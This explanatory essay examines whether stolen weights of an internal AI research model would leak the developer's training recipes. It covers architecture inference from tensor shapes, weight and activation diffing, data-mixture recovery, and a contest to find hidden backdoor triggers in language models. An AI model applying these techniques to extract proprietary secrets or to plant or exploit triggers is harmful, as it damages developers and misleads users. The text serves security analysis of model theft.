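# Whether stolen internal research models carry their developer's research recipes

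## What would a thief be looking for in a stolen research model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Most of the differences between one such model and another are in their weights, the numbers learned during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model, so AI companies guard them.

A newer worry is that someone who steals the weights of an internal research model might get the company's know-how for making models, as well as a capable model. AI companies increasingly use AI models to do AI research, and a company could train such a model further on its own code, experiment logs and research notes. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a real internal research model gives away this know-how. The evidence comes from related cases, and it is hard to judge how far each one applies.

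### How training changes the weights

At the start of training the weights are random numbers. The developer feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and works out for every weight which direction would have made the error smaller. Each weight then moves a little that way. In the simplest version:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

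The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The learning rate is a small number the developer chooses to set the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. The finished file holds the accumulated adjustments but no separate copy of the text, so it isn't obvious how much of the text anyone could recover.

Developers train models in phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. In the working definitions of *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), pretraining uses a massive and varied body of text, midtraining uses a smaller and more specialised one, and post-training uses a narrow target set that is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) documents a small open model with 3 billion weights. Its pretraining used about 11 trillion tokens. Midtraining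 added 100 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents and about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Training then continued on roughly 8 billion tokens of example conversations.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

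Supervised fine-tuning changes more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the measurement with a test suited to the number format and found the same contrast but much wider ranges, with 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36–92% after reinforcement learning.

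Rounding is part of the explanation. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning needs small learning rates to stay stable. In the experiments in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Rounding usually erases a single step of that size, but the small steps still add up in a more precise working copy of the weights.

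The share of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They also found that the changes were spread about evenly over nearly all the layers, so a thief shouldn't expect to find the new material in one part of the file.

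An internal research model is one that a developer keeps for its own AI research and has trained further on its own code, experiments or notes. Ordinary frontier weights belong to a leading general model without that extra training. The two files could have the same layout and size. Both models would be products of their developer's methods, but only the research model would have been trained on texts describing those methods. Those texts would probably cover earlier models better than the stolen one, because the developer collected them before the stolen model's training was finished.

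### What counts as a research recipe

A research recipe is the know-how needed to produce a model: the architecture (the layout of the network), the choice of data, the training settings, the design of rewards, and what the developer tried and gave up. The fullest account of such know-how as something to steal comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July, define algorithmic insights as new methods and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better, whether the gain is in efficiency, in performance, in ease of deployment or in some other useful respect. A recipe is a bundle of these. They sort them into three categories:

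- Training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. Examples are the transformer (the network design behind current language models), better ways of filtering data, and the scaling laws that tell a developer how to split a computing budget between model size and data.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, is the best-known case.
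- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and the large one checks it.

The third group matters less if only the weights are stolen. Speculative decoding is implemented in the software around the large model and needs no change to its weights, so the thief would have to look for it in whatever the model had learned from internal documents.

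RAND's definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and machine-learning knowledge that is already public. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the places where an insight can be embedded include weights, code, configurations and hardware. They add in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but don't specify which ones or how much of each.

The team's methods help explain the gap. The team interviewed eight experts, scanned the literature and held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts, ten in the room and ten by worksheet, rated how feasible various attacks were and how well various defences would hold. Most came from security engineering, security leadership, hardware security or human intelligence; the participant table lists one person under AI research and one under AI safety. That is a sound basis for judging how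 secrets escape through people and computers (the report also warns about internal coding assistants), but a thin one for judging what a trained model retains, and the team ran no experiments on that.

RAND's examples are mostly successful ideas, but failures are a large part of what a lab knows, and a rival who learns of them can skip those experiments. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building SmolLM3, the team count more than 100 ablations, small trial runs that change one thing at a time. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 hours of processor time, against 276,480 for the main run. The team complain that published reports show only what worked. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the open model OLMo 2, does report one such failure. A higher learning rate early in training made the later phase more effective, but the gain exactly offset the harm to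 the earlier phase.

### An invented recipe

It helps to have one recipe to follow through the argument. This one is invented and comes from no company:

*Raise the share of code from 20% to 45% over the last tenth of pretraining while the learning rate falls linearly to zero.*

Code makes up 20% of training tokens for the first 90% of pretraining and 45% for the last 10%. Over that last 10%, the learning rate also falls linearly to zero, at which point the weights stop changing. The recipe is mostly about timing, because code averages only 22.5% of the data over the whole run (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45), compared with 20% if its share had never changed.

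Real developers do something similar. The share of code in SmolLM3's training data rose from 12% to 15% and then 24% over three stages, and the learning rate fell linearly to zero in the last 10% of steps. The reasoning is that a model's error drops unusually fast while the learning rate is falling, so that is a good time to train it on the data the developer cares about most. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that confining the fall to the last 10% of training worked best in every domain tried. For a mathematics dataset, this made the target data about 28 times as efficient as letting the rate fall over the whole run.

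The general trick is public, so it would hardly count as a secret under RAND's definition. A company could still keep private the particular numbers and the knowledge that they work at its scale. This distinction will matter when someone questions a stolen model, because any model trained on published research might suggest using more code near the end of training.

Suppose the recipe exists inside the company in three forms.

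The first is a memo that states it in a sentence, as above.

The second is a configuration file, the list of settings that the training software reads. Hugging Face has published a real one, which gives the data mixture as bare weights (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three datasets) and the learning-rate schedule as step counts. In the invented company's file, for a run of a million steps, a new data stage would begin at step 900,000 with a code weight of 0.45, and the learning rate would start falling at the same step and reach zero 100,000 steps later. A reader would have to work out from these numbers that both changes take place over the last tenth of the run.

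The third form is 400 experiment logs, each recording the settings and score of one small run. Some runs raised the share of code to 30% and others to 60%. The runs also differed in when the increase started, and some kept the learning rate flat. No log contains the recipe, and perhaps no run used its exact settings, so the only way to infer them is to compare the runs.

The properties RAND uses to describe insights show why one like this is awkward to protect. It is only a sentence long, so an employee could memorise it or let it slip at a party. It also exists in several media at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a training recipe as an example of an insight held in code, in documents and in people's heads, each open to a different kind of theft. Its observability, or how far outsiders can detect it from the system's behaviour, is probably low, because it seems to fit RAND's category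 of a subtle training trick with no obvious signature. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include access, the number of staff who need to know the insight to do their jobs.

The recipe's value to the thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily an insight carries over to other models and hardware. Raising the share of code late in training should carry over widely, while the specific figure of 45% might be right only for one company's data. Shelf life is how long the insight gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it. It may well be short for a recipe this close to published work.

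### Would it leave with the weights?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post listing motives for stealing a model, Dave Banerjee thinks stolen weights usually wouldn't give a thief the developer's research secrets, because they reveal "the model architecture but not much else". He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents and for models that use online learning, meaning that their weights keep updating while people work with them. A thief could extract the secrets from these models by prompting them. He also suspects this may not matter, since an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets directly. Banerjee says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is better read as a clear statement of the idea than as evidence for it.

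A commenter under the post disputes Banerjee's exception, doubting that the insights behind current frontier models are in those models' training data at all. That may be right about ordinary weights, but the exception assumes that the developer did include the documents. The commenter also doubts that a thief could prompt the insights out, even with a copy taken before post-training. This objection does apply to the exception, because Banerjee gives no argument that material in the training data can be retrieved by prompting. The commenter offers no experiment either, but does allow that the stored file may reveal some of the architecture, depending on its format, and perhaps something about the training data.

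They are partly talking about different things, and it helps to separate four routes by which know-how could leave with the weights.

- Read from the file. The thief examines the stored numbers and their layout without asking the model anything. In a forum thread titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one answer points out that a weight file at least lists its blocks of numbers and their sizes, often with helpful names. Another puts the work of rebuilding an undocumented design anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel it is. The invented recipe is a harder target, because a weight file needs no entry for the share of code. Even a thief who could somehow estimate the overall mix would arrive at 22.5% and miss the timing.
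- Recalled, because a training document stated it. This is the route Banerjee and the commenter disagree about. The memo is the plain case. The configuration file is a harder one, since the model would have to reproduce several exact numbers and someone would have to turn them into a rule.
- Inferred, because the training documents implied it. Here the model has seen only the 400 logs, and the thief asks what the company does with code at the end of pretraining. A correct answer would mean that training had combined hundreds of separate results into a conclusion nobody wrote down. Neither Banerjee nor the commenter considers this.
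- Used without being stated. The thief never asks for the recipe, and sets the model to plan a training run. If it raises the share of code late and lets the learning rate fall to zero, the thief has the benefit of the recipe, whether or not the model could explain the choice. Banerjee comes near this when he imagines a stolen internal model that speeds up its holder's research fivefold, though he has general research ability in mind and not one company's methods.

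One route can fail while others still work. A developer that deleted the memo from the training data but left the logs in would have made recall much harder and inference no harder. A model that refuses every question about its developer's methods might still apply them when asked to design a training run.

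## Do AI companies train models on their own research?

Stolen weights can carry a company's private research only if that research went into training in some form. A company that wants its model to help with research can instead keep its notes in a searchable store and let the model read the relevant ones when a question comes up, which leaves the weights unchanged. A thief who copied only the weights might get the recipe in the invented company's memo about late-stage code if the company had trained on the memo, but not if it had kept the memo only in such a store.

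### Nvidia's chip-design models

In one well-documented case, Nvidia took Meta's open Llama 2 models and trained them further on its own chip-design records (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023, *ChipNeMo*). This is direct evidence that a company has trained models on its engineering secrets, but it is only an analogy for training on AI research.

The internal collection contained 23.1 billion tokens of hardware source code, documentation, bug reports and verification material. The team added some Wikipedia text and public code, and trained on about 24 billion tokens in total. They cut back the code and repeated the documentation two to four times, which raised documentation's share from 18% of the data to 34% of the training. They continued training Meta's models using ordinary next-token prediction. Training the largest model, with 70 billion weights, took 20,500 hours of processor time, about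 1.2% of what Meta had used for pretraining, or just under a week on Nvidia's 128 processors.

The team gathered all the relevant internal data they could, including material with no obvious link to their three intended applications, because they thought the extra knowledge would help. They filtered it lightly because they believed most of it was good. An AI lab that took the same approach would collect memos, configuration files and experiment logs together, so a particular recipe could end up in the training data without anyone deciding to include it.

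Liu and colleagues tested the result with 94 multiple-choice questions about Nvidia's own designs. The training raised the 70-billion-weight model's score from 52.3% to 76.6%, while GPT-4, a leading model of the time, scored 58.4%. On general circuit design, which an engineer can learn from public sources, the same training raised the score only from 67.0% to 71.7%, below GPT-4's 79.0%. So the training seems to have added private knowledge more than general skill.

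A test on an in-house programming tool supports the same conclusion. The models had five attempts at each task to write a short script for the tool. GPT-4 and the standard Llama 2 chat model solved none of the 146 easy tasks. A model trained on Nvidia's records and then on general conversations solved 19%. Adding 1,430 training examples written by Nvidia's experts, 480 of them scripts, raised this to 49%. Some of the increase may come from new facts in the examples. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the examples guiding the model towards a useful form of answer. If they're right, a model can contain much more knowledge than its initial answers show.

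The training method also matters. Many developers save money by training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaving the original weights frozen. On the 13-billion-weight model, adapters raised the average chip-design score from 47.1% to 49.6% at best, while training all the weights raised it to 57.7%. A company that customises its models only with adapters may be putting much less of its private knowledge into them.

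Liu and colleagues also compared training with look-up. Nvidia's designers wrote 88 questions from about 1,800 internal documents, and human graders scored the models' free-text answers on a seven-point scale. With look-up, the model received passages from those documents along with the question.

| Model | Without look-up | With look-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 1.99 | 3.46 |
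| The same model trained on Nvidia's records | 5.12 | 5.68 |

Both Llama models in the table had the same conversational training, so the gap between them comes from the further training on Nvidia's data. Nvidia's four versions of its trained 70-billion-weight model scored between 4.68 and 5.12 without look-up, and all four beat GPT-4 with look-up. This part of the study comes close to what a thief would do, because someone asked the models about private documents they could no longer see and got fairly good answers.

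This evidence is limited. The questions came from internal design documents that the training data probably included, and the team had deliberately repeated such documents in that data. An average grade over 88 questions also doesn't show whether the model could give an exact setting, such as a 45% share of code.

The look-up system was also weak by today's standards, with a small search model and passages of about 512 characters. Current models can search a store several times and read whole documents, so training's advantage over look-up may well have shrunk since 2023. But the best result in the table came from using both, so a company with a good searchable store could still gain by training on its contents.

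Nvidia customised an open model partly for security, to avoid sending proprietary designs to an outside AI provider. But doing so put the company's secrets into a file of weights, which someone could also steal. A leading AI lab runs its own models, so it wouldn't have this particular motive.

### What developers disclose

The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google's public summary of the model, lists training data that the company obtains or creates through its ordinary business, or gets "directly from its workforce". That could include internal code, design documents and research notes, but it could equally mean example answers that Google paid its staff to write. The phrase therefore doesn't establish that Google trains models on its internal research.

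Gemini 3 Pro is also a public product. A lab would have more reason to keep its research notes out of a model that millions of people can question than out of one that only its own researchers use. Even a complete account of the public model's training data might therefore reveal little about an internal model's.

Other disclosures are about customer data. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI developers are, the assessors gave Google zero for disclosing the main sources of product usage data that it trains on. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, William Dinneen and Vagle (2026) discuss leading labs' current promise not to train on what business customers type into their models. They argue that the labs have strong incentives to change or get around this promise, because the information would make their models more capable. If they are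 right, a lab should be even more tempted to train on its own records, which it could use without breaking a promise to customers and which would be far more useful for AI research than, say, an insurer's.

A company's heavy internal use of AI models does not show that it trains them on its own research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. But a model can work on a company's code by reading the files it needs, without any training on them. Companies can also use their code for purposes other than training, as OpenAI did when it used its own code as unseen text to test how well its models predict.

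Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect more specialised internal models. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in these companies, so automating their work would be especially valuable, and a company that got ahead this way might not release its best systems to the public. They also quote the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Outsiders who don't know which models a lab runs internally are unlikely to know what it trained them on.

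### The market in private working records

AI companies' spending gives some indirect evidence. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records with a $10 million bid (Bomey 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages, according to a court filing. Mercor, a hiring platform that also supplies data to AI labs, was the runner-up at $7.5 million. Google confirmed that the records could help improve its AI models.

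The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and Google agreed to exclude medical and disciplinary records and to have identifying details removed from the rest. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

Buyers also want engineering records, which are closer to AI research than an airline's emails are. SimpleClosure, which winds down failed startups, has handled more than 150 sales of their code and workplace data since April, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected around $15,000 more for files and messages.

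Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chat logs, code history, task records and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a startup about to be acquired, according to 财联社's Chinese news report *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's founder turned it down. Protege, which helps firms sell such data, had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying defunct startups' records to train its Grok models.

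SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog post that draws together press reports, describes a programme in which the training-data company Turing set out to buy whole private code repositories from defunct startups, along with design documents, testing logs and internal wikis. Part of the appeal is that these records preserve the work behind a finished product, including abandoned attempts, reversed changes and the ticket explaining an odd workaround, while a public program shows only what working software looks like. An AI lab's experiment logs are also full of failed attempts, and the lab already owns them.

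The prices buyers pay reflect what they expect from the data, and they could be wrong. *MIT Technology Review* noted that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world records with the alternatives. The sums are also small for companies that spend billions on computing, so some of these purchases may be cheap bets. A failed startup has few secrets left to protect, but a working lab has to weigh what it would gain from training on its logs against the harm if the resulting model leaked. The market is therefore decent evidence that developers want this kind of data, but much weaker evidence that they train on their own.

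### Less obvious ways in

A lab could also put its research into a model without training it on the text of its research documents. This argument is based on how training works, not on anything a lab has disclosed.

Surge AI, one of the buyers in this market, uses the records to build what it calls reinforcement-learning gyms. These are simulated workplaces where AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) practise and get scored. A lab could build similar exercises from its own engineering problems. For example, it could give a model the code from a training run that became unstable, as it stood before the fix, and reward any repair that makes the run stable again.

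The invented recipe could enter a model through reinforcement learning. Suppose that in each exercise, the model is given a computing budget and has to plan the data for a small training run. The lab carries out the plan and scores the resulting model. If the recipe is right, plans that raise the share of code near the end will tend to score higher, and reinforcement learning will make such plans more common. After enough rounds, the model might propose something close to 45% by default, without ever having seen the memo. A thief could then use the recipe even if the model never stated it.

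Running a new experiment for every attempt would be expensive, so a lab might instead score plans against the results of experiments it had already done, such as those in the 400 logs. The logs would then shape the model through its scores, without the model reading any of them.

Internal research can also enter the training data through transcripts of internal agents, which weakens the division between look-up and training. Suppose an agent at the invented company finds the memo in the searchable store, reads it, and plans a run based on it. If the company saves the transcript and later includes it among the best transcripts used to train the next model, the memo's contents become part of the training data.

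How much of a research memo a model learns from agent transcripts depends on which parts of them it is trained on. Developers can exclude parts of a text from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. Nvidia did this with its example conversations, training only on the answers and not on the users' questions or the instructions. A lab that treated agent transcripts in the same way would exclude the memo itself. But agents often restate what they have read before acting on it. If an agent wrote that it was raising code to 45% of the training data over the last tenth of the run because the memo recommended it, the next model would learn from that sentence because it was the agent's own output. A company could therefore train a model on the contents of its research documents while believing that it had kept them all out of the training data.

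If a developer's research does enter its models' training data, retraining more often would make that research more current. In a summary of its training data, Google (2026) gives January 2025 as the cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro and says it may update its models periodically after that. The summary has no schedule, and an update could include anything from new safety training to recent news. As an extreme example, a published forecast describes a fictional research model, Agent-2, whose developer updates it every day.

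The computing power required is unlikely to rule out fairly frequent updates. Nvidia reported that a full pass over its private data took less than a day for the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, on the same 128 processors. Today's leading models are much larger, but their developers also have far more computing power, and an update would need only the material added since the last one. If a lab retrained every month, a stolen model would have been trained on experiments from as recently as a few weeks before the theft. If it retrained every year, many of the recipes in the stolen weights could already be outdated or published.

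## What do the weights show before anyone asks the model a question?

Someone who copies a weight file can work out most of the model's architecture from the file alone. Learning how the model was trained usually requires more material, especially a copy of it from before its latest phase of training. Even then, published methods recover the general subject of that training much better than the details.

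### Reading the architecture from the file

The blocks of numbers in a weight file are called tensors, and each has a shape, such as 4,096 rows by 1,024 columns. These are the main tensors of an invented model with a common modern design:

| Tensor | Shape | What the shape gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, and a matching output tensor | 100,000 × 4,096 | A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 (the numbers that represent each token) |
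| Query and attention output, in layers 0 to 39 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 40 layers |
| Key and value, in each layer | 4,096 × 1,024 | Four query heads share each key head |
| Query scaling, in each layer | 128 | Heads of size 128, so 32 query heads and 8 key heads |
| Router, in each layer | 4,096 × 64 | 64 experts per layer |
| Three tensors for each expert | 4,096 × 1,536 | The size of each expert |

Attention is the part of a layer that lets the model use information from earlier tokens. Its parallel units, called heads, each compare a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones and collect the values that go with the best matches. Experts are small networks side by side in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

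Adding up the shapes gives about 51 billion weights, 48 billion of them in the experts. The file also records the number format. In bfloat16, which uses two bytes per weight, the model would take up about 102 gigabytes.

Some parts of the design have no weights, so they don't appear in the list. One is the number of experts the router picks for each token. The model would use about 4 billion weights per token with two experts and about 8.5 billion with eight, but the shapes would be identical. The shapes also don't show exactly how the router turns its scores into a choice. Activation functions, the fixed formulas that a model applies to the numbers between one tensor and the next, usually have no weights either.

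Position encoding, which represents the order of a model's tokens, is visible in the weights of only some designs. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* explains that the original GPT models added a learned vector for each position. These vectors would form a tensor with one row per position, so the number of rows would give the length of the longest text the model could handle. Newer models mostly use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by a fixed formula and add no tensor. A thief who found no position tensor would probably guess the rotary method, but would still need its settings.

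Trial and error could fill many of these gaps. One commenter in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests trying each standard activation function and keeping the one that gives the best test scores. But another recalls that getting Google's open Gemma model to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. Several people in the thread expect that anyone able to steal the weights could also steal some of the code, which would answer most of these questions.

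OpenAI released two open models in August 2025. For the larger one, *Introducing gpt-oss* lists 36 layers, 128 experts per layer, 117 billion weights and eight query heads to each key head. The model card, *gpt-oss*, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Anyone could have worked out these figures from the tensor shapes. The announcement also lists four active experts per token and a maximum context length of 128,000 tokens, which the shapes alone wouldn't show.

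The number format can also reveal an engineering choice. According to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI stored the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, as part of their advice that a lab can't secure its insights without first securing its weights. Architecture and number format are the clearest examples of what they might mean.

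When the weights of Meta's LLaMA models spread online in March 2023, outsiders could run and modify them, but Meta's paper had already described the architecture, data sources and learning rates. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu with 70 billion weights. Its layout matched Meta's Llama 2, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Outsiders got a capable model and a good idea of which model it was built from, but they didn't get Mistral's training data or methods.

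### Comparing the model with an earlier copy

Subtracting one set of weights from another shows which parts a developer changed. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist describes entering a contest to find triggers that the trading firm Jane Street had hidden in language models. A trigger is a kind of prompt that makes the model behave very differently. The contest had a small warm-up model and three large ones with the same layout as DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights.

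In the warm-up model, Jane Street had altered only the feed-forward tensors, which process each token separately. In the large ones, it had altered only parts of the attention. To find out what the warm-up change did, the entrant exaggerated it:

test weights = original weights + 5 × (altered weights − original weights)

With this multiplier, the model consistently began spelling out the digits of the golden ratio. This suggested that the trigger involved mathematical constants, and it turned out to be the digits of pi. For one of the large models, the entrant listed the tokens most closely aligned with the altered weights and found that many contained the letter O. This clue led the entrant to a hidden ability to play the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells. The other two large models remained unsolved, even though the entrant knew exactly which tensors had changed.

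Comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, can reveal more. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations over the samples for each of the first five tokens.

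They then interpreted this average by converting it into the tokens it most resembled, and by adding a scaled-up copy of it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When they added the scaled-up copy to a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about how to bake a cake.

The team tested 33 fine-tuned models based on seven originals, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, to favour cats, or to hide a word in a guessing game. An AI agent used the activation differences to describe what each model's fine-tuning was about, and another AI model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required identifying the right subject, and higher grades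 required specific facts.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

So the method is good at identifying the subject but much less reliable on the details. For the invented recipe, the equivalent of a 2 would be working out that the model had studied notes on training data for language models, while the 45% code figure would be one of the details.

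Minder and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to read. They think the trace is a kind of overfitting that happens because every training example shares one subject. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. Broad training in the style used for chat models left little or no trace, while training on a specialist field left a partial one.

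An internal research model would probably fall between these cases. Nvidia's chip-design training, for example, stayed within one company's work but mixed several kinds of record. An analyst examining the weights of a research model trained on a similar mix might find that it had learned about AI research, which a thief would already know.

The thief would also need the earlier copy. Contest entrants and academics can download open originals, but a leading lab doesn't publish the base model behind its internal research model, so the thief would have to steal that as well.

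### Working back to the data and settings

Two sets of weights can also help someone choose substitute training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a large collection of public text. For each document, they estimate which way training on it would push the base model's weights. They then pick a set of documents whose combined push points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. In symbols, they look for the set that gives the highest value of

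sum of u(x) · (θ_final − θ_base)

where u(x) is the change in weights that document x would cause, and θ_final and θ_base are the weights after and before fine-tuning. The dot product is large when the two changes point in the same direction.

For a model that sorts news stories into four topics, retraining on 1,000 documents chosen this way gave 80% accuracy. Random documents gave 66%, and the real training data gave 88%. The method did worse on a task with 14 categories, where it reached 60% and the real data gave 88%.

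The documents this method selects are substitutes for the original texts. In the tests on Llama models, they were hardly any closer to the real data than random documents were, by the team's measure of similarity, even though training on them produced a much better model. The method can only select from texts the thief already has, so it could pick out published papers on using more code late in training, but it couldn't reconstruct a private memo. The tests were also small, using 10,000 training examples of at most 64 tokens each.

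The proportions of the fine-tuning data may be easier to recover than its contents. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate, from only the base model and the fine-tuned one, how a developer divided that data among categories such as web text, mathematics and code. A stronger version trains a small network on synthetic mixtures to estimate the percentages from the geometry of the weight changes.

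For the invented recipe, what the thief could learn would depend on which two copies of the weights they had. Comparing the start of pretraining with the end could at best give the overall average of 22.5% code. But developers save copies during long runs, and comparing one from step 900,000 with the final weights would cover only the last tenth of training, for which a perfect estimate would be 45% code. This extrapolates from WARP, which is a method for fine-tuned models, and the last stretch of pretraining may be harder to analyse.

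With no earlier copy, an analyst has to look for patterns in the finished weights and can easily mistake a plausible guess for a finding. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they had learned to do. Claude identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts.

Claude was worse at identifying training data. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English. It guessed "English" all 15 times. But in every run it found the attention head that copies earlier text, so it could read some of the structure.

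Kundu was repeating an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar models. The two studies used different networks, so Astra isn't necessarily better than Claude at this task, but its result is a reason not to assume that Claude's failure is a fixed limit. The language models had only about 7 million weights, far fewer than any model a spy would want to steal.

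The gpt-oss weights revealed something about OpenAI's training data, which OpenAI had described as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a forum post, measured the length of each token's row in the embedding tensor. The non-English tokens with unusually long rows included Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. Asking the models to translate these phrases then gave evidence that some had appeared in training.

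Among English tokens, some of the longest rows belonged to words like "code" and "settings". The author suggested that reinforcement learning on code might have come last, or that training treats all reasoning-related tokens as especially important. A commenter objected that many influences affect row length and that only controlled experiments could separate them. A late increase in code might leave a similar hint in the invented company's model, but nobody could work out the 45% figure from it.

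The same post proposes a way to estimate the length of training. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the training text, decay may be the only thing that changes its row. In that case

final length ≈ starting length × e^(−λS)

where λ is the strength of the decay and S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Someone who knew the starting length, λ and the learning rate could solve for the number of steps. The commenter points out that this assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate input and output embeddings.

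Even if those assumptions hold, the formula gives only a total, S. If the learning rate in the invented million-step run stays constant until its final fall, S is the same as for a run of 950,000 steps at that constant rate, so the formula couldn't reveal the fall.

There is little research on recovering other settings. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) estimates the accuracy of small image-recognition networks from their weights, but not the settings used to train them. There seems to be no published study that recovers a large language model's training settings from its weights.

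### What leaves little or no trace

The order of training is hard to recover from the finished weights, because they combine the effects of every training step, and different sequences of data and learning rates can lead to similar results. The last phase may be a partial exception. Minder and colleagues compared a model with the base copy from before its chat training and could still detect narrow fine-tuning, because this later, narrower phase stood out from the chat training.

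Data filtering is difficult to infer from the weights because the removed text never affected them. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o. An analyst with only the weights might notice that the model knew little about the subject, but couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had removed the material or never collected much of it.

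In reinforcement learning, the rule that scores the model's outputs usually runs in separate software. The weights reflect the behaviour the rule encouraged, but many other rules could encourage the same behaviour. A developer might have spent months finding a rule that the model couldn't exploit, and a thief who took the weights would get the improved behaviour but not the rule.

Failed experiments leave even less evidence in the weights. Each trial run produces its own weights, which the developer deletes or stores elsewhere, so the final model contains nothing from abandoned runs. The developer could still have trained an internal research model on logs of those failures. But the analyses above wouldn't recover the logs' contents, so the thief would have to ask the model about them or give it research tasks.

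### How much of AI progress is architecture?

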